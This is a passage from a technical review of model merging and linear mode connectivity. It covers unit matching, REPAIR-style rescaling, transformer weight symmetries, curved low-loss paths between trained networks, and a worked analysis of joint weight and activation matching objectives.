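|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet20 at 8 times the width, batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet20 at 8 times the width, layer normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet50 at twice the width, ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

The original ResNet18s scored 95.5%, so the correction removed nearly all of the gap. On ImageNet, gaps of 20 and 13 percentage points remained for the two widths of ResNet50.

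The two ResNet20 rows show that the apparent contradiction comes from the type of normalisation. Batch normalisation, the standard choice, rescales each unit using averages that are collected during training and then fixed. These averages no longer suit the weaker signals in an averaged network. Layer normalisation recalculates the scale for every input, which probably stops the weakening from building up. Ainsworth's group had used layer normalisation in its CIFAR-10 networks. It used batch normalisation in its ImageNet networks, but recalculated the averages after merging, as Jordan's group had suggested.

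Qu and Horvath (2024), in *Rethinking Model Re-Basin and Linear Mode Connectivity*, later tested the two parts of the correction, rescaling and shifting, separately. Weight matching alone gave an averaged VGG16 an accuracy of 14% on CIFAR-10. REPAIR raised this to 75%, and rescaling without shifting raised it to 84%. Shifting without rescaling gave 10%, which is chance level. Removing the biases from the networks helped about as much as rescaling did. This makes sense for ReLU networks, because without biases, weakening all the signals in a layer by the same factor shrinks the final scores without changing which is highest. With biases, the weakened signals are added to constants that have not shrunk, which can change the highest score.

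The units were in the same order at 14% and at 84%, so a better match can't explain the improvement. A large part of some barriers is therefore a side effect of averaging, and a high barrier can make two networks look less alike than they are.

But a low barrier after rescaling can make the units seem better matched than they are. Averaging weakens the signals only because the paired units differ. At a correlation of 0.4, one unit accounts for just 16% of the variance in its partner. If two units have the same mean, the same variance $v$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the mean squared difference between their activations is $2(1-\rho)v$. This is $1.2v$ at a correlation of 0.4 and $2v$ for unrelated units, so the matched units still have 60% of the error of unrelated ones. Even so, the averaged network can work almost as well as the original networks after rescaling.

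Rescaling still can't fully replace matching. Qu and Horvath applied REPAIR to averages of two VGG16s, with and without matching, and measured how much the activations varied in the fifth convolutional layer. The average standard deviation was about 7.5 and 8.0 in the original networks, 7.0 in the matched average and 1.9 in the unmatched average.

REPAIR also complicates the case for the original conjecture, because the conjecture concerns the straight line between two sets of weights and a corrected network no longer lies on that line. Jordan's group acknowledged this and concluded that such a correction seems necessary at practical widths unless the networks use layer normalisation.

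### One ordering for a whole training run

If matching finds a real correspondence between units, the same ordering should work on networks other than the two used to find it. Sharma and colleagues found that an ordering chosen for two fully trained networks also worked on their earlier checkpoints. For VGG-16 networks with layer normalisation, the error barrier between the trained networks was around 70% without reordering. With reordering, the barrier stayed between 3% and 8% throughout training. The start of training is a weak test, because both networks are then near chance accuracy and averaging can't make them much worse.

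Sharma's group took a partly trained network and continued its training several times with different batch orders. After about the fifth epoch, these continuations no longer had a barrier between them. The ordering that aligned the two parent networks also aligned their continuations.

Another of their experiments involved no averaging. They trained network A, then repeatedly deleted the smallest 20% of its remaining weights and retrained it, which gave a pattern of which weights to keep. They reordered the units of an independently trained network B to match A's, applied the pattern to B, reset B's remaining weights to earlier values, and retrained it. B matched the accuracy of the full network with as little as 7% of its weights. Without the reordering, the transferred pattern failed at every level of pruning. This is better evidence of a correspondence between units than a low barrier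 is, because no effect of averaging, such as variance collapse, can explain it.

Joining many networks at once is harder than joining pairs. Sharma and colleagues distinguish *weak* connectivity, where each pair of networks may need its own ordering, from *strong* connectivity, where each network has one ordering that works with all the others. For ten networks, weak connectivity allows 45 choices of ordering, one per pair, while strong connectivity allows only ten. They argue that the existing evidence supported only weak connectivity.

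To test the strong version, they matched networks A and B separately to a third network, C, and then measured the barrier between A and B. The barrier fell as the networks became wider but stayed much higher than when A and B were matched directly. The search methods may partly explain this. In the similar three-network test on VGG11 in an earlier section, only a small barrier remained after weight matching. Averaging five MNIST networks also worked, although MNIST is an easy task.

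Sharma's group also noticed that people often misquote the formal conjecture of 2021. In its original wording, one reordering of network A removes the barriers between A and every other network in the set, with those networks left as they are. If the set also contains every reordered copy of its members, the reordering of A must work for a copy of another network B with its units reordered in the same way. Undoing this shared reordering doesn't change the barrier, so A and B have no barrier between them in their original order either. Taken literally, then, the conjecture implies that sufficiently wide networks don't need reordering. In 2021 this would have looked plainly wrong for most networks.

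### Why width should help

Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues (2024) proved the conjecture for some trained networks with one hidden layer in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*. They showed that if two such networks are wide enough and train for the same time with small enough steps, then with high probability some reordering makes them linearly connected. At every point on the line between them, the network's output is close to the corresponding weighted average of the two original outputs.

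The proof uses the fact that in a very wide network of this kind, the weights of different units evolve almost independently. Each network's units are then like a large random sample from the same population. If two large groups of people from one population line up by height, each person stands opposite someone of nearly the same height. Similarly, almost every unit in one network has a counterpart in the other with nearly the same weights.

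Units are much harder to match closely when they have many inputs, because all their input weights have to be similar at once. For a layer of $m$ units with $n$ inputs each, Ferbach and colleagues proved that if the weights are random and spread out in all directions, the squared mismatch can't shrink faster than $m^{-2/n}$. With two inputs, doubling the width can halve the mismatch. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, halving it would take about $10^{118}$ times as many units. Depth makes the problem worse, because the width the theory requires for each layer grows exponentially with the width required for the previous layer.

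Real networks are much narrower than this, so the successes must depend on trained weights being less spread out than random ones. Ferbach's group proved that much smaller widths are enough when the weights lie close to a low-dimensional space. In their tests on MNIST, matching tended to work better when the weights or activations had a lower effective dimension. They also improved weight matching by counting weight differences more heavily in directions that the incoming activations often take, as in the earlier formula $\operatorname{tr}(\Delta W\, C\, \Delta W^\top)$.

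The theorem for trained networks assumes a bounded activation function such as the sigmoid, which excludes ReLU. Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer trained to imitate another network. In their setting, the barrier after reordering falls, rises and then falls again as the width increases, a pattern called double descent.

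### Wide networks that need no reordering

All this work assumed that width helps by making good matches available. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that very wide networks can be averaged without matching. The table shows the accuracy lost at the midpoint, in percentage points.

| Network and data | Width multiplier | No reordering | After weight matching |
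|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 16 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 16 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The results varied a lot between pairs of networks, so they don't prove that weight matching is harmful, but it clearly wasn't necessary. Shuffling one network's units at random before averaging also kept accuracy high. This is close to what the literal wording of the 2021 conjecture implies.

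Ito and colleagues explain the result with two conditions. The first is the one that the merging method from late 2026 deliberately searches for: each network's weights give almost no response to the other network's activations. The second is that ReLU acts almost linearly on the sum of the two networks' signals, which happens when different units are active in each. In a network without biases, the first layer of the average then computes half the sum of the two original layers. In the second layer,

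$$\frac{W_A + W_B}{2}\cdot\frac{z_A + z_B}{2} = \frac{W_A z_A + W_B z_B}{4},$$

because the cross terms $W_A z_B$ and $W_B z_A$ are zero. Each further layer halves the result again. After four layers, the final scores are one-eighth of the average of the two networks' scores. The averaged network therefore picks the same answers as an ensemble of the two, but with far too little confidence. That is why the group had to rescale the final scores before the loss barrier came close to zero.

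Measurements supported both conditions. In the widest networks, most units hardly responded to any input, and the active units of networks A and B rarely occupied the same positions. If only 5% of the units in each network were active, in random positions, about 95% of A's active units would line up with inactive units in B, and another random shuffle would make little difference.

Two networks from the previous section show how this can work without any matching units. On the inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), both $|x_1 + x_2|$ and $|x_1 - x_2|$ equal 1, and each needs two hidden units. Give both networks four hidden units, and let the first use units 1 and 2 while the second uses units 3 and 4, with all other weights at zero. The averaged network computes

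$$\tfrac14|x_1 + x_2| + \tfrac14|x_1 - x_2|,$$

which is 1/2 on all four inputs. Doubling the output gives a perfect fit, although the two networks share no active units and compute different functions.

Weight matching would make this average worse. It would move the active units from separate positions into the same positions, because that reordering reduces the weight error the most, from 12 to 8. The average would then compute either $|x_1|$ or $|x_2|$, each of which is 0 on two of the four inputs.

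Ito's result depends on the training settings. The group used strong weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each training step and tends to leave fewer units active. With weight decay 30 times weaker, large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20. The experiments also covered only fairly simple image tasks. Zhang and colleagues still write that, for ordinary networks, straight-line connections typically fail for the raw weights and often appear once researchers account for symmetries.

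Averaging can also work without reordering when each unit has the same role in every run. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) study architectures that encourage this, for instance by fixing some of each unit's incoming weights at constants that are the same in every run. Some units can then compute a given feature with smaller adjustable weights than others can. Training tends to favour small weights, so it may put the feature in the same unit each time.

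Bürgin and colleagues show that units can remain interchangeable on real data even when the architecture has no exact permutation symmetry. A design might cut a unit off from one pixel, for example, but that pixel's brightness may be predictable from neighbouring pixels the unit still receives.

Randomly shuffling one network's units can help distinguish the two cases. If the units have the same roles in both networks, the shuffle should ruin the average. If the average works because the networks' active units rarely overlap, the shuffle should make little difference, as Ito's group found. The same control is useful after matching, because a low barrier is evidence of matched units only if other orderings give a higher one.

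*Git Re-Basin* passes this test, since averaging the networks without matching their units made performance much worse. But its low barriers don't measure how closely the paired units agree, which requires comparing their activations directly. Jordan's group measured a typical correlation of 0.4, which suggests a fairly loose match.

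## Rotations, other symmetries and curved paths

Most of the networks in the matching experiments so far apply a non-linear function to each hidden unit separately, which leaves reordering and scaling as their main symmetries. Transformers also contain steps with no such function, and these steps allow many more changes to the weights that keep the network's output the same. A search that only reorders units can therefore leave a barrier between two transformers even when an exact match exists.

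### Changing coordinates inside an attention head

A transformer represents each token (part of a word, say, or a patch of an image) by a list of numbers, and its attention heads move information between tokens. For tokens $m$ and $n$ with lists $x_m$ and $x_n$, written as rows, a head computes a *query* $x_m W_Q$ and a *key* $x_n W_K$. The score for the pair is the dot product of the two:

$$(x_m W_Q)(x_n W_K)^\top = x_m\, W_Q W_K^\top\, x_n^\top.$$

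The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average the tokens' *values* $x_n W_V$, and an output matrix $W_O$ converts the result back to the original size.

There is no non-linear function between $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so they have the same freedom as two linear layers in a row. For any invertible matrix $U$, one can set

$$W_Q' = W_Q U, \qquad W_K' = W_K (U^{-1})^\top,$$

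because $U$ and $U^{-1}$ cancel in the product. Suppose that the query is (3, 1) and the key is (2, 4), which gives a score of 6 + 4 = 10. Adding the query's first entry to its second gives (3, 4), and subtracting the key's second entry from its first gives (−2, 4). The score is still −6 + 16 = 10, although no reordering of (3, 1) gives (3, 4).

The same cancellation works between $W_V$ and $W_O$. In a transformer with six layers of eight 64-dimensional heads, these changes have 393,216 adjustable numbers in total.

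Averaging the weights of two heads that compute the same scores can produce a head that computes different ones. Suppose each head has one dimension, with $W_Q = W_K = 1$ in the first and $W_Q = W_K = -1$ in the second. The product $W_Q W_K$ is 1 in each head, but the averaged weights are both 0, so the averaged head gives every pair of tokens the same score.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier theorem that, apart from degenerate cases, the only symmetries of a single attention layer are reordering the heads and making these invertible changes inside them. Adding position information to the tokens before the layer doesn't change these symmetries, because it only shifts the inputs.

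Many recent language models instead use rotary position encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on the tokens' positions. The score becomes $x_m W_Q R_{m-n} W_K^\top x_n^\top$, and $U$ cancels only if it commutes with the rotation $R_{m-n}$. The encoding rotates the entries in pairs, each pair at its own speed. Tran and colleagues proved that the only changes to the queries and keys that still preserve the score are rotating and scaling each pair. For a head with 64 dimensions, this leaves 64 adjustable numbers for the query–key product instead of 4,096. Rotary encoding doesn't restrict the changes allowed in the value–output product.

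### Rotating the residual stream

All the layers of a transformer read from and add to a shared list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*. The feed-forward layers between the attention layers are small MLPs. The only way to rearrange their hidden units without changing the output is to reorder them (or rescale them, if they use ReLU). Normalisation is the only non-linear step on the residual stream itself.

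The simplest kind of normalisation, RMSNorm, divides the list by the root mean square of its entries. Rotating a list doesn't change its root mean square, so rotating before RMSNorm gives the same result as rotating afterward. One can therefore rotate everything that the layers write to the stream, and undo the rotation wherever a layer reads from it, without changing the network's output. All the layers share the stream, so they must all use the same rotation. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each entry by a learned scale, which one must move into the next layer's weights before rotating.

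LayerNorm, the older standard, also subtracts the mean of the entries, which a general rotation doesn't preserve. For example, one rotation takes (3, 4) to (5, 0), which LayerNorm then turns into (1, −1). Applying LayerNorm to (3, 4) first gives (−1, 1), which the same rotation takes to (0.2, 1.4).

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues get around this in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) by moving the subtraction into the weights before the normalisation and the learned scales into the weights after it. This leaves RMSNorm and does not change the network's function. Tran's group objects that this gives only a variant of linear mode connectivity, because the straight line now joins two rewritten networks.

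The paper sorts the exact symmetries into four classes and also studies a fifth kind of change that preserves the function only approximately:

| Change | Where it applies | Is the function preserved? |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering (permutation) | Feed-forward units, attention heads | Exactly |
| Splitting one unit into several (semi-permutation) | ReLU units, attention heads | Exactly |
| Rotation or reflection (orthogonal) | Residual stream | Exactly with RMSNorm, or with LayerNorm after rewriting |
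| Any invertible matrix | Query–key and value–output products | Exactly, but rotary encoding restricts the query–key changes |
| Soft reordering | Feed-forward units, attention heads | Only nearly |

Splitting replaces a head with, for example, two copies that contribute 30% and 70% of its output. This requires spare heads, so splitting offers nothing beyond reordering when the two networks have the same width.

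A soft reordering matches each unit with a weighted mixture of units. This can change what the network computes, because averaging before a ReLU can give a different result from averaging after it. If two ReLU units receive 2 and −2, their activations are 2 and 0, which average to 1, but averaging the inputs first gives 0. Theus's group found that soft reorderings often improved the network at the midpoint but also changed the network at the end of the line. A low barrier is then weaker evidence about the original pair, because one endpoint is no longer equivalent to the original trained network.

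### Barriers between transformers before and after rotation

Theus's group adapted the three matching methods from *Git Re-Basin*. For weight matching, they compare two heads by the squared differences between their query–key products and between their value–output products, then solve an assignment problem to pair the heads. They pair feed-forward units in the usual way. For the residual stream, they collect the weights that read from or write to it into tables $R_A$ and $R_B$ and find the rotation $O$ that minimises $\lVert R_A - R_B O \rVert^2$. The exact solution is $O = U V^\top$, where $U S V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $R_B^\top R_A$. Because each of these choices affects the others, they repeat the process, which converged after about five rounds for vision transformers.

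Their *learned matching* starts from this solution and improves it using the training loss, much like the straight-through method. At each step, it forms a weighted average of network A and the transformed network B, giving A between 40% and 60% of the weight. It then adjusts the reorderings and the rotation to reduce the averaged network's loss.

The group tested six-layer vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and small six-layer GPT-2 language models on a collection of books. The table gives the loss barriers on test data. In the "reordering only" version, the method could reorder the entries of the residual stream but not rotate it.

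| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Reordering alone removed most of the barrier, but only rotation eliminated it for the vision transformers. The GPT-2 barrier of 0.41 is still substantial. A language model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token, so a rise of 0.41 cuts that probability by about a third. The rise of 4.35 without matching divides it by 77.

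Learned matching directly optimises the network near the midpoint, so its low barriers could reflect an arrangement that suits only one pair of networks, as happened with the straight-through method on VGG11. But learned matching left the reorderings from weight matching essentially unchanged and mainly adjusted the rotation, mostly by less than 45°. Theus and colleagues call these adjustments minor, though 45° is a large angle if it applies in many directions at once. Learned matching removed the barriers in one or two epochs when it started from the matched weights, but barriers remained after 15 epochs without weight matching first.

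Rotations can also align networks of different widths, because a narrow residual stream fits inside a wider one without changing the function. But when the group joined vision transformers with streams of 256 and 512 dimensions, the loss rose noticeably near the narrower network.

### When a closer match doesn't help

A smaller weight error doesn't guarantee a working average. In *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) match the insides of attention heads using only rotations, which makes the best choice easy to calculate. For the queries and keys, they in effect add each bias to its weight matrix as an extra row, then take the singular value decomposition of

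$$(W_Q^A)^\top W_Q^B + (W_K^A)^\top W_K^B,$$

where A and B label the two networks. Multiplying its two matrices of singular vectors gives the rotation. They can then rescale the queries by a number and the keys by its inverse to bring the weights closer still. Matching a pair of models took a few seconds.

On two vision transformers, this method reduced the distance between the weights more than reordering did. But the accuracy of their plain average on CIFAR-10 rose only from 7.6% to 10.2%, about the same as random guessing (10%). With a stronger merging method, accuracy rose from 32.1% to 32.5%. Some gains on language models were larger, but those models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, so they started out much closer together than independently trained ones. The method leaves the residual stream unrotated, which may explain why the vision transformers still failed to average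 well.

Tran's group matches heads in two stages. It first pairs the heads by their products, then searches for the invertible matrix that brings each pair's separate weights closest together. To test the method, the group reset only the first attention layer of trained transformers and retrained it several times with the rest of the network frozen. Choosing the best order of heads left 62–91% of the original loss barrier. Also rotating the coordinates inside the heads reduced this to 10–16%, and allowing other invertible changes reduced it to 7–11%. Most of the barrier in this experiment therefore came from the choice of coordinates inside the heads, as in the example of the two heads with weights 1 and −1.

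When the group reset whole networks, they found linear connections after matching only on small datasets. Barriers remained on ImageNet and on three large text datasets (WikiText-103, Enwik8 and One Billion Word), even after they tried many orders of the heads. They suggest that the loss landscape may become too complex for straight-line connections as models and datasets grow.

The search may also have left out an important symmetry. It covers heads and feed-forward units but not rotations of the residual stream, which were essential in Theus's experiments. Retraining one layer doesn't test this, because the frozen layers keep the stream's coordinates fixed. Tran's group acknowledges that nobody has a complete list of a deep transformer's symmetries or a way to certify that a match is the best possible.

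Other architectures have their own symmetries. Mixture-of-experts models use a gating mechanism to score several small networks, called experts, and combine their outputs according to the scores. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) show that the model's output stays the same if the experts are reordered along with their scores, or if the same amount is added to every score. They also show that matching the experts of independently trained models reveals linear connections between the models.

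### Neurons that keep the same role

An architecture either has a symmetry or lacks it, but the barriers in experiments vary by degree. Bürgin and colleagues help explain why by studying architectures in which some units can compute a feature with smaller adjustable weights than others. They measure how much larger the adjustable weights would have to be if two units exchanged roles.

In a simple version, each unit $i$ has fixed incoming weights $f_i$, and training adds adjustable weights to them. To end up with total weights $a$, the unit needs adjustable weights of $a - f_i$, at a cost of $\lVert a - f_i \rVert^2$. If units 1 and 2 have total weights $a_1$ and $a_2$, exchanging their roles raises the cost by

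$$2\,(a_1 - a_2)\cdot(f_1 - f_2).$$

For example, suppose the fixed weights are (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the task needs one unit with total weights (3, 1) and another with (−1, 3). If the fixed weights are assigned to these units in that order, the squared distances between fixed and total weights add up to 1 + 1 = 2. In the reverse order they add up to 13 + 25 = 38, so training should settle on the first assignment.

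How easily the two units can exchange roles also depends on the data. If the two inputs are always equal, only the sum of a unit's incoming weights affects its activation. Each unit's fixed weights add up to 3, so either unit can reach a sum of 4 or 2 equally easily, and exchanging their roles is no harder than keeping them.

Bürgin's group tested this on artificial data that varied in 2, 8 or 32 independent directions, using networks with 64 hidden units and the same scale of fixed weights. Without any reordering, averaging two networks reduced training accuracy by 46.4, 15.7 and 6.1 percentage points respectively. With only two directions of variation, many pairs of units could exchange roles with little effect. Each figure comes from just two pairs of networks, but the trend is large and fits the theory.

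Removing the exact symmetry wasn't enough on MNIST and CIFAR-10 either. When the researchers fixed some of the weights at zero, in a different pattern for each unit, high barriers remained between the unmatched networks. Reordering the units reduced these barriers about as well as in ordinary networks. When the fixed weights were large random values instead of zeros, the MLPs could be averaged directly, and the ResNets could to some extent. The units' existing order also gave activation correlations nearly as high as the best order, as one would expect if the units kept the same roles.

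Fixing the roles keeps the network closer to its random starting features, and this effect grows as the fixed weights get larger compared with the adjustable ones. The researchers prove that such a network can't approximate some functions well. Their theory also covers only exchanges between units, one layer at a time, so it doesn't explain the barriers that rotations cause in transformers.

### Building a path that bends

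If no matching removes the barrier on the straight line, a curved path may still avoid it. Proofs that these paths exist usually assume very wide networks or other strong conditions, so researchers have also tried to build such paths directly between trained networks.

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, build a path from network A to network B without reordering any units:

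1. Choose a layer or group of layers and move its weights a small fraction of the way towards B's.
2. Rescale the moved weights to restore their original variance. Moving a fraction $s$ of the way towards unrelated weights of equal variance multiplies the variance by $(1-s)^2 + s^2$, which is one-half at the midpoint.
3. Train the network briefly, until its loss falls below a chosen threshold or it reaches a limit on the number of steps.
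4. Rescale the weights again and record the result as the next point on the path.
5. Repeat thousands of times, gradually including more layers, usually from the input towards the output.

For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the training loss stayed at about 0.04 or less along the whole path, and stayed below 0.006 in a more carefully tuned run. An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3. The group repeated the experiment at least ten times for ResNet18, a deeper convolutional network called DLA, and a small transformer, and got consistent results. The group also found paths for several other image classifiers, including VGG, DenseNet, MobileNet and EfficientNet.

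The recorded points are separate, so the researchers checked some of the short straight segments between them and found no barriers. They also joined networks trained with different learning rates and weight decay, whose weights differed in scale. For these networks, they first shrank one network's weights gradually, retraining along the way, until their scale matched the other's.

Two methods from 2018 had already produced curved paths, but Tian and colleagues question how well they work. The released code for one of them uses the same random seed for every run by default. Two networks trained with the same seed had closely aligned weights in most layers, with cosine similarities of up to 0.98, compared with nearly zero for networks with different seeds. When Tian's group gave the method two networks with different seeds, the loss on its path exceeded 1.15. The default is a serious problem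 for anyone who reuses the code, but it doesn't by itself prove that the original experiments used related networks.

The other method, AutoNEB, starts with a straight line and repeatedly bends it away from high loss. In four new runs on ResNet20, the highest loss along the path ranged from 0.52 to 1.65, whereas the original paper reported 0.03. The comparison with Tian's method isn't quite fair, because ResNet20 is much smaller than ResNet18, and smaller networks have fewer spare units that let a path avoid a barrier.

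### Paths between image generators and image–text models

Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) extend the method in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* to a diffusion model, which generates pictures of flowers by removing noise step by step, and to NanoCLIP, a contrastive model that learns to give matching photographs and captions similar representations.

They changed the order in which the layers move to suit each architecture. The diffusion model has skip connections between its early and late layers, so they worked from both ends towards the middle. For NanoCLIP, they alternated between two blocks of the image network and one layer of the text network. They also retrained with Adam instead of plain stochastic gradient descent. Adam adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

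The training loss stayed below 0.04 for the diffusion model and reached at most 0.09 for NanoCLIP, whereas AutoNEB's paths peaked at 0.17 and 6.69 respectively. The optimiser mattered much more than the order in which the layers were moved. Replacing Adam with stochastic gradient descent could raise NanoCLIP's loss by a factor of about 100, while moving the layers in order from input to output raised the average loss by only 0.002. But the study connected just one pair of networks of each kind, so it doesn't show how reliably the method works on them.

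Even when training loss stays low along a path, the networks between its ends can perform worse on new data. Along the diffusion model's path, the test loss rose as high as 0.15, not far below AutoNEB's peak of 0.18, before falling to about 0.04 at the end. Yao and colleagues generated 1,000 images at each of 41 points on the path, and the images from intermediate points were generally worse than those from the endpoints. Tian's group saw a similar rise in test loss for ResNet18.

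Two solutions can therefore have high loss on the straight line between them and still be connected by a curved path of low loss. For example, in experiments by Entezari's group, averaging separately trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 without matching them first destroyed nearly all of their accuracy. Such networks share a basin if any low-loss path between them is enough, but not if a basin must contain the straight line between any two of its solutions.

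Tian and colleagues suggest that all the solutions that stochastic gradient descent finds may belong to one connected region. This remains a conjecture, but their method shows how a search can get past a loss barrier on the straight line between two networks. The method repeatedly moves the weights towards B, which reduces the weight error, and then trains the network to bring the loss back down, which pushes the path off the straight line.

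## Minimising weight error and activation error together

Instead of lowering the weight error and the loss by turns, as Tian's group did, a search can add two errors together and minimise the sum. Network A stays fixed, B's weights vary, and the search minimises the *joint objective*

$$J = \lambda\,E_{\text{weight}} + (1-\lambda)\,E_{\text{output}},$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ only the weights count, and B turns into a copy of A from any starting point. At $\lambda = 0$ only the outputs count, and B can stop at any network with the same outputs as A. Values in between might seem to combine the advantages of both, but the search can then stop far from A even though a perfect match exists.

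### A search that stops on the wrong branch

Take a network with one input, one linear hidden unit and one output. If the incoming weight is $w$ and the outgoing weight is $a$, the network computes $f(x) = awx$. Let A have $a = w = 1$, and let the average of $x^2$ over the inputs be 1. The output error is then $(aw-1)^2$, and

$$J = \lambda\big[(a-1)^2 + (w-1)^2\big] + (1-\lambda)(aw-1)^2.$$

The perfect fits are the points with $aw = 1$. They form two separate branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Any continuous path between the branches must pass through $a = 0$, where the network outputs 0 and the output error is 1.

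Suppose that B starts at (−1, −1). This is an equivalent copy of A, because flipping both signs leaves $aw$ unchanged. The output error is 0 and the weight error is 8. Gradient descent uses the derivatives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial a} = 2\lambda(a-1) + 2(1-\lambda)w(aw-1), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial w} = 2\lambda(w-1) + 2(1-\lambda)a(aw-1).$$

These are equal whenever $a = w$, so B's two weights stay equal throughout the search. If $t$ is their common value, each derivative becomes

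$$2(t-1)\big[\lambda + (1-\lambda)\,t(t+1)\big].$$

Descent can stop only where this is zero, which happens at the target, $t = 1$, and at

$$t = \frac{-1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 4\lambda/(1-\lambda)}}{2}.$$

For $\lambda = 0.1$, the two extra solutions are −0.873 and −0.127. B starts at −1 and moves up towards the target, so it reaches −0.873 first and stops there.

| Point $(a, w)$ | Weight error | Output error | $J$ at $\lambda = 0.1$ |
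|---|---|---|---|
| Start (−1, −1) | 8 | 0 | 0.800 |
| Stopping point (−0.873, −0.873) | 7.01 | 0.057 | 0.753 |
| Saddle (−0.127, −0.127) | 2.54 | 0.968 | 1.125 |
| Target (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the stopping point, the weight error pushes both weights up towards 1, and the output error pushes them equally hard back towards the negative branch. Small random steps wouldn't get B out of this minimum, because $J$ rises in every direction (its second derivative is 2.51 along the line $a = w$ and 0.63 across it).

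B can't avoid the saddle by taking another path either. Subtracting one derivative from the other shows that a stationary point with $a \ne w$ would need $aw = 1/(1-\lambda)$ and $a + w = 1$. Two real numbers that sum to 1 have a product of at most 1/4, so no such point exists. Every path from the stopping point to the target must therefore climb to at least 1.125.

The square root in the formula for $t$ is real only if $\lambda$ is at most 0.2. Above 0.2, the false minimum is gone, the target is the only stationary point, and descent with small enough steps reaches it from any starting point.

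That threshold depends on how one measures the weight error. Averaging over the two weights instead of summing would raise the threshold from 0.2 to 1/3. In a network with a million weights, the sum is a million times the average, so a value of $\lambda$ means little unless the paper also states how it scaled each error.

### An apparent trade-off

Someone might repeat this search with several values of $\lambda$, always starting from (−1, −1):

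| $\lambda$ | Final $a = w$ | Weight error | Output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.944 | 7.56 | 0.012 |
| 0.10 | −0.873 | 7.01 | 0.057 |
| 0.15 | −0.771 | 6.27 | 0.164 |
| 0.20 | −0.5 | 4.5 | 0.563 |

Weight error and activation error are both zero at the target, so there is no inherent trade-off between them, even though one falls as the other rises. At $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, the search gets stuck at a point that is worse than the target on both errors.

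*Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard terms for minimising several errors together. One solution *dominates* another if it is no worse on any error and better on at least one. A solution is *Pareto optimal* if no other solution dominates it, and the errors of all such solutions make up the *Pareto front*. If B's weights can take any values, they can equal A's, which makes both the weight error and the output error zero. The front is then the single point (0, 0).

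Gradient descent on a weighted sum generally guarantees only a *Pareto stationary* solution, where some weighted average of the errors' gradients is zero. Every row of the table meets this condition. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) cites a classic result that the minimisers of a weighted sum are Pareto optimal, which applies to any solution with the lowest value of $J$ over all candidates.

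This gives an easy check on real searches, where nobody knows the best solution in advance. Researchers can record both errors at the end of every run and look for a run that another run beats on both. If $\lambda$ was strictly between 0 and 1 and both runs had the same candidates, the beaten run can't have found the lowest value of $J$. The other runs may have missed it too. All five rows above would pass the check if nobody had tried $\lambda = 0.3$.

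### Real trade-offs between equivalent copies

A trade-off is possible only if a constraint rules out A's own weights. The natural choice is to allow only equivalent copies of B, as weight matching does. These copies all have the same outputs, so the output error is constant and minimising $J$ is the same as minimising the weight error. Only the error on the hidden activations, or something like the loss of the averaged network, can then conflict with the weight error.

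For example, suppose two networks, A and B, each have two hidden ReLU units with outgoing weights of 1, and the only input in the data is (1, 0). The units' incoming weights are (1, 0) and (2, 3) in A, and (1, 3) and (2, 0) in B. Both networks output 3.

In the existing order, the hidden activations are 1 and 2 in both networks, so the activation error is 0. The weight error is 18, all of it from weights on the second input, which is always 0. Swapping B's units cuts the weight error to 2 but raises the activation error to 2. If the activation error replaces the output error in $J$, then $J$ is $18\lambda$ for the existing order and 2 for the swapped order, so the existing order has the lower $J$ when $\lambda$ is below 1/9.

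With more candidates, a weighted sum can miss some of the Pareto-optimal ones. Suppose that three copies of B have weight and activation errors of (2, 10), (7, 7) and (10, 2). None dominates another. Their values of $J$ are $10 - 8\lambda$, 7 and $2 + 8\lambda$. For any $\lambda$, the first or the last value is at most 6, so minimising $J$ never selects the (7, 7) copy. Chen and colleagues give the general rule that a weighted sum finds only solutions on the convex part of the front, and finds only the endpoints if the whole front is concave.

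Whether a front is concave depends partly on how the errors are measured. Squaring all the errors in this example gives (4, 100), (49, 49) and (100, 4), and the balanced copy now has the lowest weighted error at $\lambda = 0.5$, with 49 against 52 for the other two. Squaring doesn't change which copies dominate which. The choice between a distance and its square can therefore determine which match a joint search can find.

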